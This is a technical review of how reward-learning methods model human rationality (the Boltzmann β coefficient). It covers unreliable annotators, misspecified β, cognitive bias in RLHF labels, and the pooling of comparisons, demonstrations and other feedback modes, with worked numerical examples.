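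They tested this in simulations with four annotators and 200 random seeds. Noisy annotators answered at random, and adversarial ones had β = −1.

| Annotators | Correct direction, rewards start at zero | Correct direction, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The likelihood is the same for both directions, so which one the model learns depends only on the starting point and the training process. Hosseini and colleagues also tried every mix of reliable, noisy and adversarial annotators in a group of ten. When rewards started at zero, TriTrust found the correct direction about 99% of the time if reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, but did little better than chance if there were equal numbers of each.

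The assumption that most informative annotators are reliable therefore anchors the sign. Weaker information could also anchor it, such as the knowledge that one particular annotator is reliable or the right answer to an easy comparison. Hosseini and colleagues leave such external anchors to future work.

They also trained simulated robots with TriTrust. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole and one of the four annotators was adversarial, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The best of the three rival methods succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. Here each annotator judged different pairs, so only the shared reward network linked their answers, and the identification theorem does not apply.

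A normalisation can change how well training works, even though it cannot change how well a model fits. TriTrust's raw weights start at 0.01, which would make the first updates to the reward tiny. Dividing by the largest weight raises them all to 1. In an experiment with two reliable, two noisy and one adversarial annotator, this division was not enough, because the noisy annotators still had too much influence. The walking robot's return levelled off at about 550. It rose to about 950 when the researchers also gave less weight to annotators with low trust.

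### Choices with uncertain outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, a learner may have to estimate people's beliefs as well as their rewards and β. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studies a Boltzmann model in which an option's value is its expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by the probabilities the person assigns them. Helzner calls the rationality coefficient "sensitivity". He gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, so the unit of utility is the gap between them.

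These endpoints do not fully separate β from the rest of the model, because choices depend on β times the difference in expected utility. If the log-odds between two options are 2, β could be 4 with expected utilities of 0.75 and 0.25, or 8 with expected utilities of 0.625 and 0.375.

Helzner used parameter recovery to see what the data could determine. He drew true values of β, beliefs and utilities from the model's prior, simulated choices, fitted the model to them and compared the estimates with the true values. The estimates of β had little bias, and their 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations. The beliefs and utilities remained very uncertain because a change in one could largely offset a change in the other, so the choices revealed little about either separately.

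The accurate recovery of β depends partly on the prior on beliefs and utilities. This prior implies how far apart expected utilities usually are, which lets the model estimate β from the product of β and the difference in expected utility. The simulations used a correct prior by design. If a real person's options were closer in expected utility than the prior implied, the estimate of β would tend to be too low.

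Lotteries with known probabilities can be used to estimate β. Suppose one lottery offers a 90% chance of the best outcome and another a 60% chance, with the worst outcome otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, their expected utilities differ by 0.3, so log-odds of 1.2 for choosing the first lottery imply β = 4. This calibrates β on a known reward, and the estimate transfers only if people have the same β when probabilities are known as when they have to judge them. Helzner assumes this but does not test it.

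In theory, a varied enough set of lotteries identifies both β and the utilities. Helzner compared this with what happens in small samples, using 100 simulations:

- Increasing the number of choices with unknown probabilities from 25 to 50 reduced the error in β by 27.1%, with a 90% interval from 15.0% to 38.5%.
- Replacing 25 of those 50 choices with lotteries increased the error by 8.1%, with an interval from a 22.0% increase to a 6.8% reduction.
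- The same replacement narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8%.

The lotteries may have helped so little because the correct prior already supplied much of the same information. They might be more useful when the prior is wrong, which these simulations did not test.

Helzner also applied the model to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about insurance claims and gambles. Each task had 30 items, each described by 32 features, so the beliefs about every item could vary freely. He found that the differences in expected utility could move in all 29 possible independent directions. One of these directions shrinks every difference by the same percentage, and a slightly higher β cancels that change exactly. The choices alone could not determine β, so its level depended on the prior. For the insurance task, Helzner had raised the prior median of β from 1 to about 20 so that the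 model would predict a reasonable share of good choices.

Helzner estimated how β changed with the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, for each combination of model and task. He found support for a change in two of the four combinations. Such comparisons are easier to defend than estimates of β's level, because he used the same items and prior at every sampling temperature for a given task.

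He warns against comparing β between studies with different outcomes, and the same problem limits how far a calibrated β can transfer. Suppose prizes range from 0 to 3 dollars in one study and from 0 to 30 dollars in another, and utility is proportional to money. A person with the same noise in dollars in both studies would have a β ten times as high in the second, because the gap between the best and worst outcomes is ten times as large.

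## What happens to the learned reward when rationality is misjudged?

A learner that assumes the wrong β for a single feedback mode still ranks the options correctly if it can freely rescale the reward to compensate. Many learners cannot, because their designers fix the length of the reward weights, allow only rewards on a grid, or set a prior on the reward's size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes an upper limit on the length of the weights, so in its analysis a wrong β amounts to a rescaled reward only if the rescaled weights stay within that limit.

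When the reward's size is fixed, a wrong β changes which rewards look plausible. Suppose a robot's reward is a weighted sum of speed and safety, with true weights of 0.5 and 0.87, which form a vector of length 1. People with β = 1 compare two pairs of trajectories. They pick the faster trajectory 62% of the time when the pair differs by one unit of speed, and the safer one 70% of the time when the pair differs by one unit of safety. The learner knows that the weight vector has length 1 and finds the best-fitting direction from unlimited answers. The table gives its estimate of the safety weight divided by the speed weight. The true ratio is 1.73.

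| Assumed β | Equal numbers of both questions | Ten times as many speed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 (correct) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.72 |

With β = 2, the learner assumes fewer errors than people make. Smaller weights would fit the answers better, but the length is fixed, so lowering one weight raises the other. The learner therefore lowers the speed weight, especially if most of the answers are about speed. With β = 0.5, it assumes more errors than people make, so it raises the weight that most of the answers are about. In the unequal case, this wrongly puts the speed weight above the safety weight. If the length were not fixed, the learned value would be 1.73 in every cell.

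### Ghosal and colleagues' experiments

Ghosal and colleagues simulated the case where the reward's size is fixed. A simulated person guides a robot across a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles to a goal in the bottom-right corner. Each of the four colours has its own reward, and the four rewards form a vector of length 1. The learner considers 1,000 candidate vectors and updates their probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule.

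For calibration, the learner picks four rewards at random, and the person, who knows each reward, answers five queries about it. The learner then finds the β that makes these 20 answers most likely. Finally, the person answers five queries about a reward hidden from the learner. Ghosal and colleagues compared a learner that used the fitted β with one that used a default of 1 and one that used the true β.

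Each learner was scored on a plan made with its posterior mean, the average of the candidate rewards weighted by their probabilities. The score, normalised regret, is 0 if the plan is as good as one made with the true reward and 1 if it is no better than random behaviour.

The fitted β worked almost as well as the true one for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. The default β did much worse when people were very noisy, because it overestimated their rationality. When people were more rational than the default assumed, all three values gave about the same regret. These results support calibrating β when the reward's size is fixed, but calibration needed four times as many answers as the task itself.

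### Why overestimating β does more harm

The asymmetry comes from how a learner treats mistakes. At β = 0, each answer to a comparison has a probability of 50%. Raising β from there can at most double the probability of a correct answer, but can reduce the probability of a mistake by any factor. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the probability of choosing B is 12% at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 2 and 0.03% at β = 4. With a high assumed β, one mistake can make the learner reject the true reward.

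Ghosal and colleagues state this as Proposition 3. If the best available option has reward r\* and the person chooses one with reward r, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most

exp(−β̂ (r\* − r))

where β̂ is the assumed coefficient. This upper limit falls exponentially as β̂ grows.

According to Proposition 2, the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases, but the proof covers only the two extremes. At β̂ = 0, feedback has no effect and the learner keeps its prior. As β̂ → ∞, it keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was best. Between these extremes, confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely and both favour the chosen option, one by a gap of 1 and the other by a gap of 3. The learner gives the second candidate a probability of 50% at β̂ = 0 and 57% at β̂ = 1, and the probability returns to 50% as β̂ →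 ∞.

Proposition 1, which is meant to show that underestimating rationality is safe when people make no mistakes, is false in general. It states that the true reward then maximises the likelihood for every finite β̂. This is trivially true at β̂ = 0, where every reward fits equally well, but for positive β̂ the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. In the robot example, a person who never errs gives two answers, picking the faster trajectory in one and the safer trajectory in the other. At β̂ = 1, the true weights give this pair of answers a probability of 43.8%, while equal weights of 0.71 give it 44.9%, so the true reward is not the best fit.

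#### Is it better to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β when no accurate estimate is available. Their regret results support this for five randomly chosen queries. But when they measured the squared error in the reward weights, even a default that was too low did worse than the fitted β. They attribute the difference to constant shifts in the reward, which can leave behaviour unchanged. Averaging may also contribute, because a learner with a low β̂ spreads its probability over weight vectors that point in many directions, which makes their average short. An average with the right direction but half the true length leads to the same plan but has a squared error of 0.25. This error matters only if the learned reward is later added to another one.

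A test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also favours low guesses of β. The paper simulated demonstrators with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly optimal, and trained a learner with each value on each demonstrator. The learner's Gaussian prior on the reward of each tile set the typical size of the rewards. Across 30 random seeds, the paper measured the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action.

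With one demonstration, the learner did best when it assumed a β lower than the true value. With 7 or 15 demonstrations, the results depended more on the assumed β, and a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate. However, these results measure how closely the learner matched the demonstrator's probabilities, which it can do without recovering the right reward.

The speed and safety example shows when a low guess for β can fail. Assuming half the true β barely changes the ratio of the weights when there are equal numbers of both questions, but with ten times as many questions about speed, it distorts the order of the weights more than assuming double the true β would. As β̂ approaches zero, the fitted weights point towards whatever most of the answers favoured, so features that come up often receive too much weight. More answers in the same proportions do not correct this.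 A low guess is therefore a reasonable hedge when there are few answers and the questions cover the features evenly, but a developer who mostly asks about one feature needs a better estimate of β.

### When errors lean in one direction

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated demonstrations by people with three systematic biases, which no Boltzmann coefficient describes exactly:

- Myopia: the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
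- Extremal bias: the person focuses on the most intense moment of a trajectory instead of its total reward.
- Optimism or pessimism: the person overestimates the probability of good or bad outcomes.

Each simulated person made Boltzmann choices with β = 1, but based them on biased values. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. With myopia and extremal bias together, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases. The last two values have standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10, so the difference between them is uncertain.

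Calibration can fail for a biased person because the fitted β changes with the reward. Ghosal and colleagues found that β varied little between rewards for myopic people and more for optimistic ones. They also measured how closely Boltzmann behaviour could match each bias. For extreme optimism or pessimism, the match was poor under every candidate reward. For myopia with a discount factor of 0.1, the match was good but almost equally so under every candidate reward, so the learner could not tell which reward was right.

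Fitting β helped partly because the default was too high. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrations, it performed closer to the fitted β, while raising it to 5 made performance worse. Fitting helped little when myopic people gave stops instead of demonstrations.

#### Worse than learning nothing

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), an earlier paper by the same research group, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about assuming Boltzmann choice. Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with a range of biases in 20 small random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner assigned probabilities to 64 candidate rewards, and they scored it by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Giving all 64 candidates equal probability results in a log loss of 4.16.

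When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a myopic person may settle for a small reward nearby because they cannot see far enough ahead to find a larger one. A learner that assumes the person weighed both rewards will infer that the distant one is not much larger.

Chan and colleagues did not fit β, so the learner in their test may have used too high a β as well as a model that left out the person's bias. The candidate rewards also came from a fixed grid, which limited how far the learner could compensate by rescaling them. In one example, a person with β = 100 behaves differently when two prizes are worth 4 each than when they are worth 1 each. If β is fixed in advance, the learner treats such differences as evidence about the size of the rewards. Lowering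 β would have limited the damage, since a learner with β = 0 keeps its prior.

The learner often did much better when it modeled the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. It also did better than it did under the Boltzmann assumption when it modeled one kind of myopia as another, confusing a low discount factor with a short planning horizon.

Biased behaviour could reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour, but only if the learner models the bias accurately. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of a random guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

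#### Can a lower β correct biased labels?

More recently, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tested whether changing β can counteract biased comparisons when training language models. It used questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, each with one correct and one biased answer. Three quarters of the simulated labels favoured the biased answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train the language model Mistral-7B, and tested the result on new questions from the CogBias dataset.

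| β in the reward model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training on the biased labels | 42.4% |
| Fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or random | About 1.7% |
| Set separately for each comparison | 67.6% |

No fixed β helped because, under the scaling rule, β changes the size of the reward gap but not which answer has the higher reward. A three-to-one majority for the biased answer has log-odds of 1.10, so that answer's reward is higher by 1.1 at β = 1 and by 11 at β = 0.1.

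In the successful version, another language model estimated how likely the chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and biased choices received a lower β. Suppose there are three biased labels for every correct one, and correct labels receive β₁ while biased labels receive β₂. The learned reward is then higher for the correct answer only if β₁ is more than three times β₂.

Each of these values depends on which answer the person picked, so they are weights on the labels and do not measure how noisily people choose. If the correct answer's reward is higher by 1, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 71% and the wrong answer 48%, which add up to more than 100%.

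The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β for the 21 types it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types with accuracy below 55%. The researchers also used some labelled examples to correct the judge and tune the weights. The learner therefore overcame the majority of biased labels by using outside information about which answers to trust.

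### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one result suggesting that the reward errors can be large and another suggesting that they stay small. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts people's choices exactly.

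Hong and colleagues' negative result applies to any task with continuous actions. However little a person's behaviour is allowed to diverge from the model's predictions, there is a possible person who stays within that limit but leads the learner to a reward whose weights have a squared error more than half the largest possible. They prove this by constructing a person who is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the dataset and otherwise behaves almost as the model predicts. They consider such a person unlikely in practice.

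The positive result requires the log-likelihood, as a function of the reward weights, to curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. This condition is called strong log-concavity. The theorem then gives

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average is over the states that the person visits. Hong and colleagues also showed that, for people with mistaken beliefs about the environment or the wrong discount factor, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the mistake.

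The theorem gives a weak guarantee when β is wrong. Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 0.5, people have β = 1 and the learner assumes β = 0.1. With unlimited comparisons and no limit on the reward's size, the learner estimates a gap of 5, a squared error of 20.25. The divergence is only 0.024, because at the true gap the assumed model predicts that people choose the better option 51% of the time instead of 62%. However, c is only 0.00235 for gaps up to 5, so the bound on the squared error is 20.8. The theorem therefore allows a large squared error, although this error does not affect the ranking of the options.

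Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to squared error for this reason. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which demonstrations rarely determine, and don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that ignores scaling and other changes that preserve the ranking of policies, so a wrong β causes no error by their measure if the reward can take any size.

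By this measure, other mistakes are much more serious. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities, the learned reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. The cause is again potential shaping and redistribution, which are harmless only if the learner has the discount factor and the transition probabilities right. Restricting the possible rewards might prevent this, if the true reward is still among them.

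Skalse and Abate also prove that, under the Boltzmann model or any other continuous model, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. For example, reward gaps of 0.001 and −0.001 at β = 1 lead people to choose the first option 50.025% and 49.975% of the time. Their distance measure counts this reversal as complete disagreement, although acting on the wrong gap would lose only 0.001 in reward. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how much people care about the choices the learner gets wrong.

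*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the Boltzmann model is robust to many more kinds of error than a model in which people always act optimally. Replacing a doubtful β with an assumption of perfect behaviour would therefore be a mistake.

Hong and colleagues' experimental results were more reassuring than the worst cases. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the reward stayed small when the divergence was small. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players of the landing game, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As they moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the reward error shrank. But the learner had to find only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad. When a reward has many weights, one error can more easily be mistaken for another.

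### Choosing which feedback to ask for

So far, the learner has had no control over which feedback it receives. If it has control, its assumed β also determines which queries it chooses. Ghosal and colleagues let their learner pick the query with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the reward.

They found that demonstrations were the most informative mode when people were highly rational, but that comparisons were more informative when people were noisy. This was true even if people had the same β in both modes. In a simplified version of their explanation, a person cares about one of ten features and either likes or dislikes it, which gives 20 equally likely reward functions. Each feature has two options, one with more of it and one with less. The option that suits the person has a reward of 1, its opposite has −1, and the other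 18 have 0, as do 980 neutral options. In a demonstration, the person can choose any of the 1,000 options. In a comparison, they choose between the two options for one feature.

| β in both modes | Information from a comparison | Information from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 bits | 0.0004 bits |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 4.1 bits |

At β = 10, a demonstration almost always reveals which feature the person cares about, while nine out of ten comparisons are about the wrong feature. At β = 0.5, the person usually demonstrates a neutral option, which reveals very little. A comparison is then more informative because it leaves out the neutral options. A rule such as "start with demonstrations, then refine with comparisons" can therefore waste queries when the person is noisy.

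In the main test of active learning, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. Ghosal and colleagues gave the learner either these values or the default of 1 for every type of feedback, and they varied the values used to choose queries separately from those used to interpret the answers.

Using the correct values to choose queries was particularly important. The defaults did not reflect that comparisons were by far the most reliable mode, so the learner chose worse queries. Once it was asking for comparisons, interpreting them with β = 1 instead of 10 did less harm. The advice to guess low therefore applies better to interpreting answers than to choosing queries. However, the test does not isolate the effect of underestimation, because the default also overstated the rationality of demonstrations by a factor of ten.

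The result changed when the learner overestimated the person's rationality in every feedback mode. In one test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, but the learner assumed 10 for all three. Correct values then mattered more for interpreting feedback than for choosing which kind to request. The learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable mode, but it trusted them too much. In another test with overestimated values, comparisons were the most reliable mode, and the learner needed correct values both to choose feedback and to interpret it.

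### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58. The participants saw a reward for each tile colour and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction unless the participant pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour.

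The researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on four of the five rewards, then used that β to infer the fifth. They repeated this for each reward and compared the regret with that of a learner that assumed β = 1.

| Feedback | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Lower regret, with a particularly large benefit | 0.0001 |

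Participants made few errors in comparisons, which left little for calibration to improve. The p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because the tests treated the 35 trials, five from each person, as independent even though each person's trials shared most of their calibration data. Participants were also following rewards the researchers had given them, so the study does not test whether the fitted β still holds when people express their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt an assigned reward in other settings.

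## What happens when every mode is given the same rationality?

Suppose a developer pools comparisons and clicks, assuming β = 1 for both. If people are four times as rational in comparisons, the developer has the wrong ratio of coefficients, and perhaps the wrong common level too. The wrong ratio can change how much one feature matters relative to another, even with unlimited data, while the wrong level only rescales the learned reward, as long as the reward can take any size.

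### The pooled estimate

Suppose the reward of a response is a weighted sum of its accuracy and politeness, with true weights θ = (1, 1). People have rationality β₁ = 4 in comparisons and β₂ = 1 in clicks. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes β = 1 would get weights of (4, 4) from comparisons alone and (1, 1) from clicks alone. Each set of weights correctly implies that the two features matter equally.

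Pooling forces the learner to choose one vector of weights, w, for both modes. Near its peak, the log-likelihood of mode m is roughly quadratic:

ℓₘ(w) ≈ constant − ½ (w − βₘθ)ᵀ Iₘ (w − βₘθ)

The information matrix Iₘ measures how steeply the log-likelihood falls as w moves away from the peak. It grows with the number of answers, and its entries are larger for features that vary more between the options. If we treat both matrices as fixed, the sum of the two log-likelihoods is highest where

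I₁(w − β₁θ) + I₂(w − β₂θ) = 0

and therefore

w = (I₁ + I₂)⁻¹ (β₁I₁ + β₂I₂) θ

Suppose that the comparisons are mostly between responses that differ in accuracy, and the clicks mostly between responses that differ in politeness. Let I₁ = diag(9, 1) and I₂ = diag(1, 9), where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix that is zero elsewhere. The learned weights are

- accuracy: (4 × 9 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 3.7
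- politeness: (4 × 1 + 1 × 9) / 10 = 1.3

The learner estimates that accuracy matters 2.8 times as much as politeness. It would score a response higher for gaining one unit of accuracy and losing two units of politeness, although people would on balance like that response less. Collecting ten times as many answers in both modes would not change the estimate, because both matrices would be multiplied by ten and the factor would cancel in the formula.

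An exact calculation gives a similar result. Suppose each question is about two responses that differ by half a unit in one feature, and people pick the better response 88% of the time in comparisons and 62% of the time in clicks. There are equal numbers of comparisons and clicks. Nine-tenths of the comparisons are about accuracy and the rest about politeness, while nine-tenths of the clicks are about politeness and the rest about accuracy. When the two modes are pooled, people pick the better response in 85.5% of the accuracy questions and 64.8% of the politeness questions. The fitted weights are 3.5 for accuracy and 1.2 for politeness.

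Ghosal and colleagues' learner did worse when every mode had the same default rationality, partly because it asked for the wrong feedback, but the error discussed here arises even if the learner doesn't choose the questions.

### When the bias vanishes

The direction of w is right if the two coefficients are equal or if the information matrices are proportional, meaning that both modes cover the features in the same proportions. In both cases, w is θ multiplied by a weighted average of β₁ and β₂. When β₁ and β₂ differ, the direction is right only if I₁θ and I₂θ lie along the same line. In the example they are (9, 1) and (1, 9), which do not.

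Asking the same questions in both modes makes the matrices closer to proportional, but this works well only when the reward gaps are small. Suppose accuracy matters twice as much as politeness, and people answer the same half-unit questions equally often in both modes. The pooled fit then gives a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2, because mixing two coefficients flattens the choice curve at large gaps.

The ratio also stops mattering as β → ∞, because no coefficient remains in that limit. Larian and colleagues use a single β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, which does no harm in this case.

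The bias is largest when the modes do not overlap. If every comparison were about accuracy and every click about politeness, the learned weights would be (4, 1), and the learner could not detect the mistake from the data. If the modes overlap, the learner can estimate the ratio of the coefficients instead of assuming it.

### Why a loss weight does not correct the ratio

Developers often balance feedback modes by multiplying each one's loss, the negative log-likelihood, by a chosen number. This is different from giving the mode its own rationality coefficient. For a comparison between two options whose features differ by z, the two methods move the weights in proportion to

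- loss weight c: c × (y − F(w·z)) z
- assumed coefficient β̂: β̂ × (y − F(β̂ w·z)) z

where y is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and F is the logistic curve. Averaged over many answers, the adjustment is zero when the predicted probability matches the observed one. The loss weight makes each adjustment larger but does not change where they stop. The coefficient is inside the prediction, so doubling it halves the weights at which the mode settles.

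Multiplying the clicks' loss by 4 therefore has the same effect as copying every click four times. Clicks still favour weights of (1, 1) and comparisons still favour (4, 4). For assumed coefficients β̂₁ and β̂₂, the local approximation becomes

w = (β̂₁²I₁ + β̂₂²I₂)⁻¹ (β̂₁β₁I₁ + β̂₂β₂I₂) θ

The table compares the two methods in the example, where the true ratio of the weights is 1.

| β assumed for comparisons | β assumed for clicks | Weight on clicks' loss | Learned weights | Accuracy ÷ politeness |
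|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (3.7, 1.3) | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | (3.1, 1.1) | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | (1.2, 1.0) | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | (2.0, 1.3) | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

A loss weight of 4 doesn't change the ratio, and a weight of 2 would make it slightly worse. A very large weight helps only because the learner then almost ignores the comparisons. With coefficients of 8 and 2, the overall level is wrong but the ratio between them is right, so the only effect is that the learned reward is half as large.

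When the coefficients are right, both modes lead to the same weights, so any positive loss weights give the correct answer with unlimited data. The choice of loss weights then affects only the precision of the estimate.

### Care that varies between features

A single coefficient per mode may be too simple. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own coefficient, because a person demonstrating how to carry a cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The usual trade-off between β and reward then applies to each feature separately, so the demonstrations cannot show whether the person forgot about the laptop or did not care about it.

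Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person what they are, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. It then fits one reward to both sets, with high coefficients for the features the person presumably attended to in each set and low ones for the rest. Merker and colleagues tune these two values on simulated feedback rather than estimating them for each person.

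Pooling the two sets of demonstrations under one vector of rationality coefficients can distort the learned reward, even if their information matrices are proportional. Suppose a person gives ten demonstrations with β = 4 for the cup and 0 for the laptop, then five with those values reversed. If both features matter equally and every demonstration is equally informative, a learner that assumes β = 1 throughout gives the cup a weight of 2.7 and the laptop 1.3.

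In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after the robot named the neglected feature raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. Naming the feature also changed what people demonstrated, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of separate coefficients.

### Hand-set weights and training in stages

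Earlier methods mostly avoided the question of relative rationality. Baur and colleagues describe a robotics method that summed the losses for demonstrations, corrections and preferences, and the influence of each depended on design choices such as sampling rates. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) say the standard approach is to train on demonstrations first and then fine-tune on comparisons. They warn that a learner may forget information that appears only in the demonstrations.

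In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, and comparisons were better later. This supports collecting the feedback in that order but not fitting it in stages, because the joint likelihood doesn't depend on the order.

Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, fits all the feedback jointly and allows each piece its own rationality β. It treats a demonstration as a choice over the trajectories that the learning agent has produced so far. With equal shares of comparisons and demonstrations, it reached an average return of 5,650 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, compared with 1,540 for the best version of the two-stage method. LEOPARD also used rankings of the demonstrations and a different stopping rule, so the gap cannot be attributed to joint fitting alone. It weights each source's loss roughly by the amount of data from that source,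 which does not correct a wrong β.

### A separate reward model for each mode

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained six reward models on simulated feedback, one for each of these modes:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections, which improve on a given trajectory
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions
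- comparisons between two such groups

Each model learned from about 10,000 pieces of feedback, and the researchers tested the models in ten environments. The models' outputs have different units. The rating model predicts points on the rating scale, while the description model predicts the environment's reward. The comparison model's output has no natural unit. The model's training labels contained no errors in the main experiments, so the scale of its output depends on when training stops and how strongly training penalises large parameters.

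Metz and colleagues put the six models' outputs on a common scale by subtracting each model's running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. They then either average the outputs or give more weight to models with less uncertainty, which they measure by the disagreement between several versions of the same model.

Standardising can remove the bias from a wrong ratio. In the accuracy and politeness example, separate models would learn (4, 4) and (1, 1), and dividing each by its standard deviation would make them identical. But a plain average ignores how much information each mode provides about each feature. With those information matrices, averaging the two rescaled estimates gives the accuracy weight a standard error about six times that of a joint fit with the right coefficients, though the politeness weight would be almost as precise.

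Standardising also amplifies the output of a model that has learned mostly noise until it varies as much as a good model's. Potential shaping is another problem because it can change a reward's standard deviation without changing the best behaviour. The running statistics also depend on the states the agent visits, so the combined reward can change during training.

On HalfCheetah, the combined reward did as well as the best single mode and clearly better than the average of the six. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, combinations without corrections did better than each of their component modes, while a combination of four modes that included corrections did relatively poorly. An equal average gives weak modes as much weight as strong ones, and Metz and colleagues suggest that corrections,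 the weakest mode in those trials, may have held that combination back.

### One reward with a likelihood for each mode

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. One neural network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of each action in each state, and another predicts Q-values. The networks are trained to find rewards that make all the feedback likely, with penalties for departing from a standard normal prior and for disagreeing with the Q-values. MAVRL doesn't need a separate step to rescale one mode to match another, because every likelihood refers to the same reward and the noise parameters convert between that reward and each mode's scale.

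The next table shows MAVRL's scores, scaled so that 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward. In the grid worlds, the full set contained 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops. In the equal-budget columns, the total number of pieces of feedback is constant.

| Task | Best single mode | All four modes | Best single mode, equal budget | All four modes, equal budget | Separate models, averaged |
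|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 | 94.1 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | – |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 | 59.9 |

Joint fitting beat the average of separate models on all four tasks where Baur and colleagues compared them, although the gap was small on the grid with sparse reward. In the grids, it beat the best single mode largely because it had more feedback. With an equal feedback budget, all four modes together did no better than the best single mode on the grid with a cliff and worse on the grid with a trap. The difference on the third grid was within the noise. Some pairs of modes still did well, such as ratings with demonstrations, which scored 99.1 on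 the grid with a cliff.

#### What the learner knew in advance

These experiments do not show that MAVRL can discover how noisy each mode is. According to the appendix, the learner assumed fixed noise parameters, and in the main experiments the simulator used the same values to generate the feedback:

- **Comparisons:** β was 5 in every task.
- **Demonstrations:** β was 10 in the grids and 5 elsewhere.
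- **Ratings:** The noise level was 1, and the simulator placed the cutpoints at percentiles of the true reward per step.
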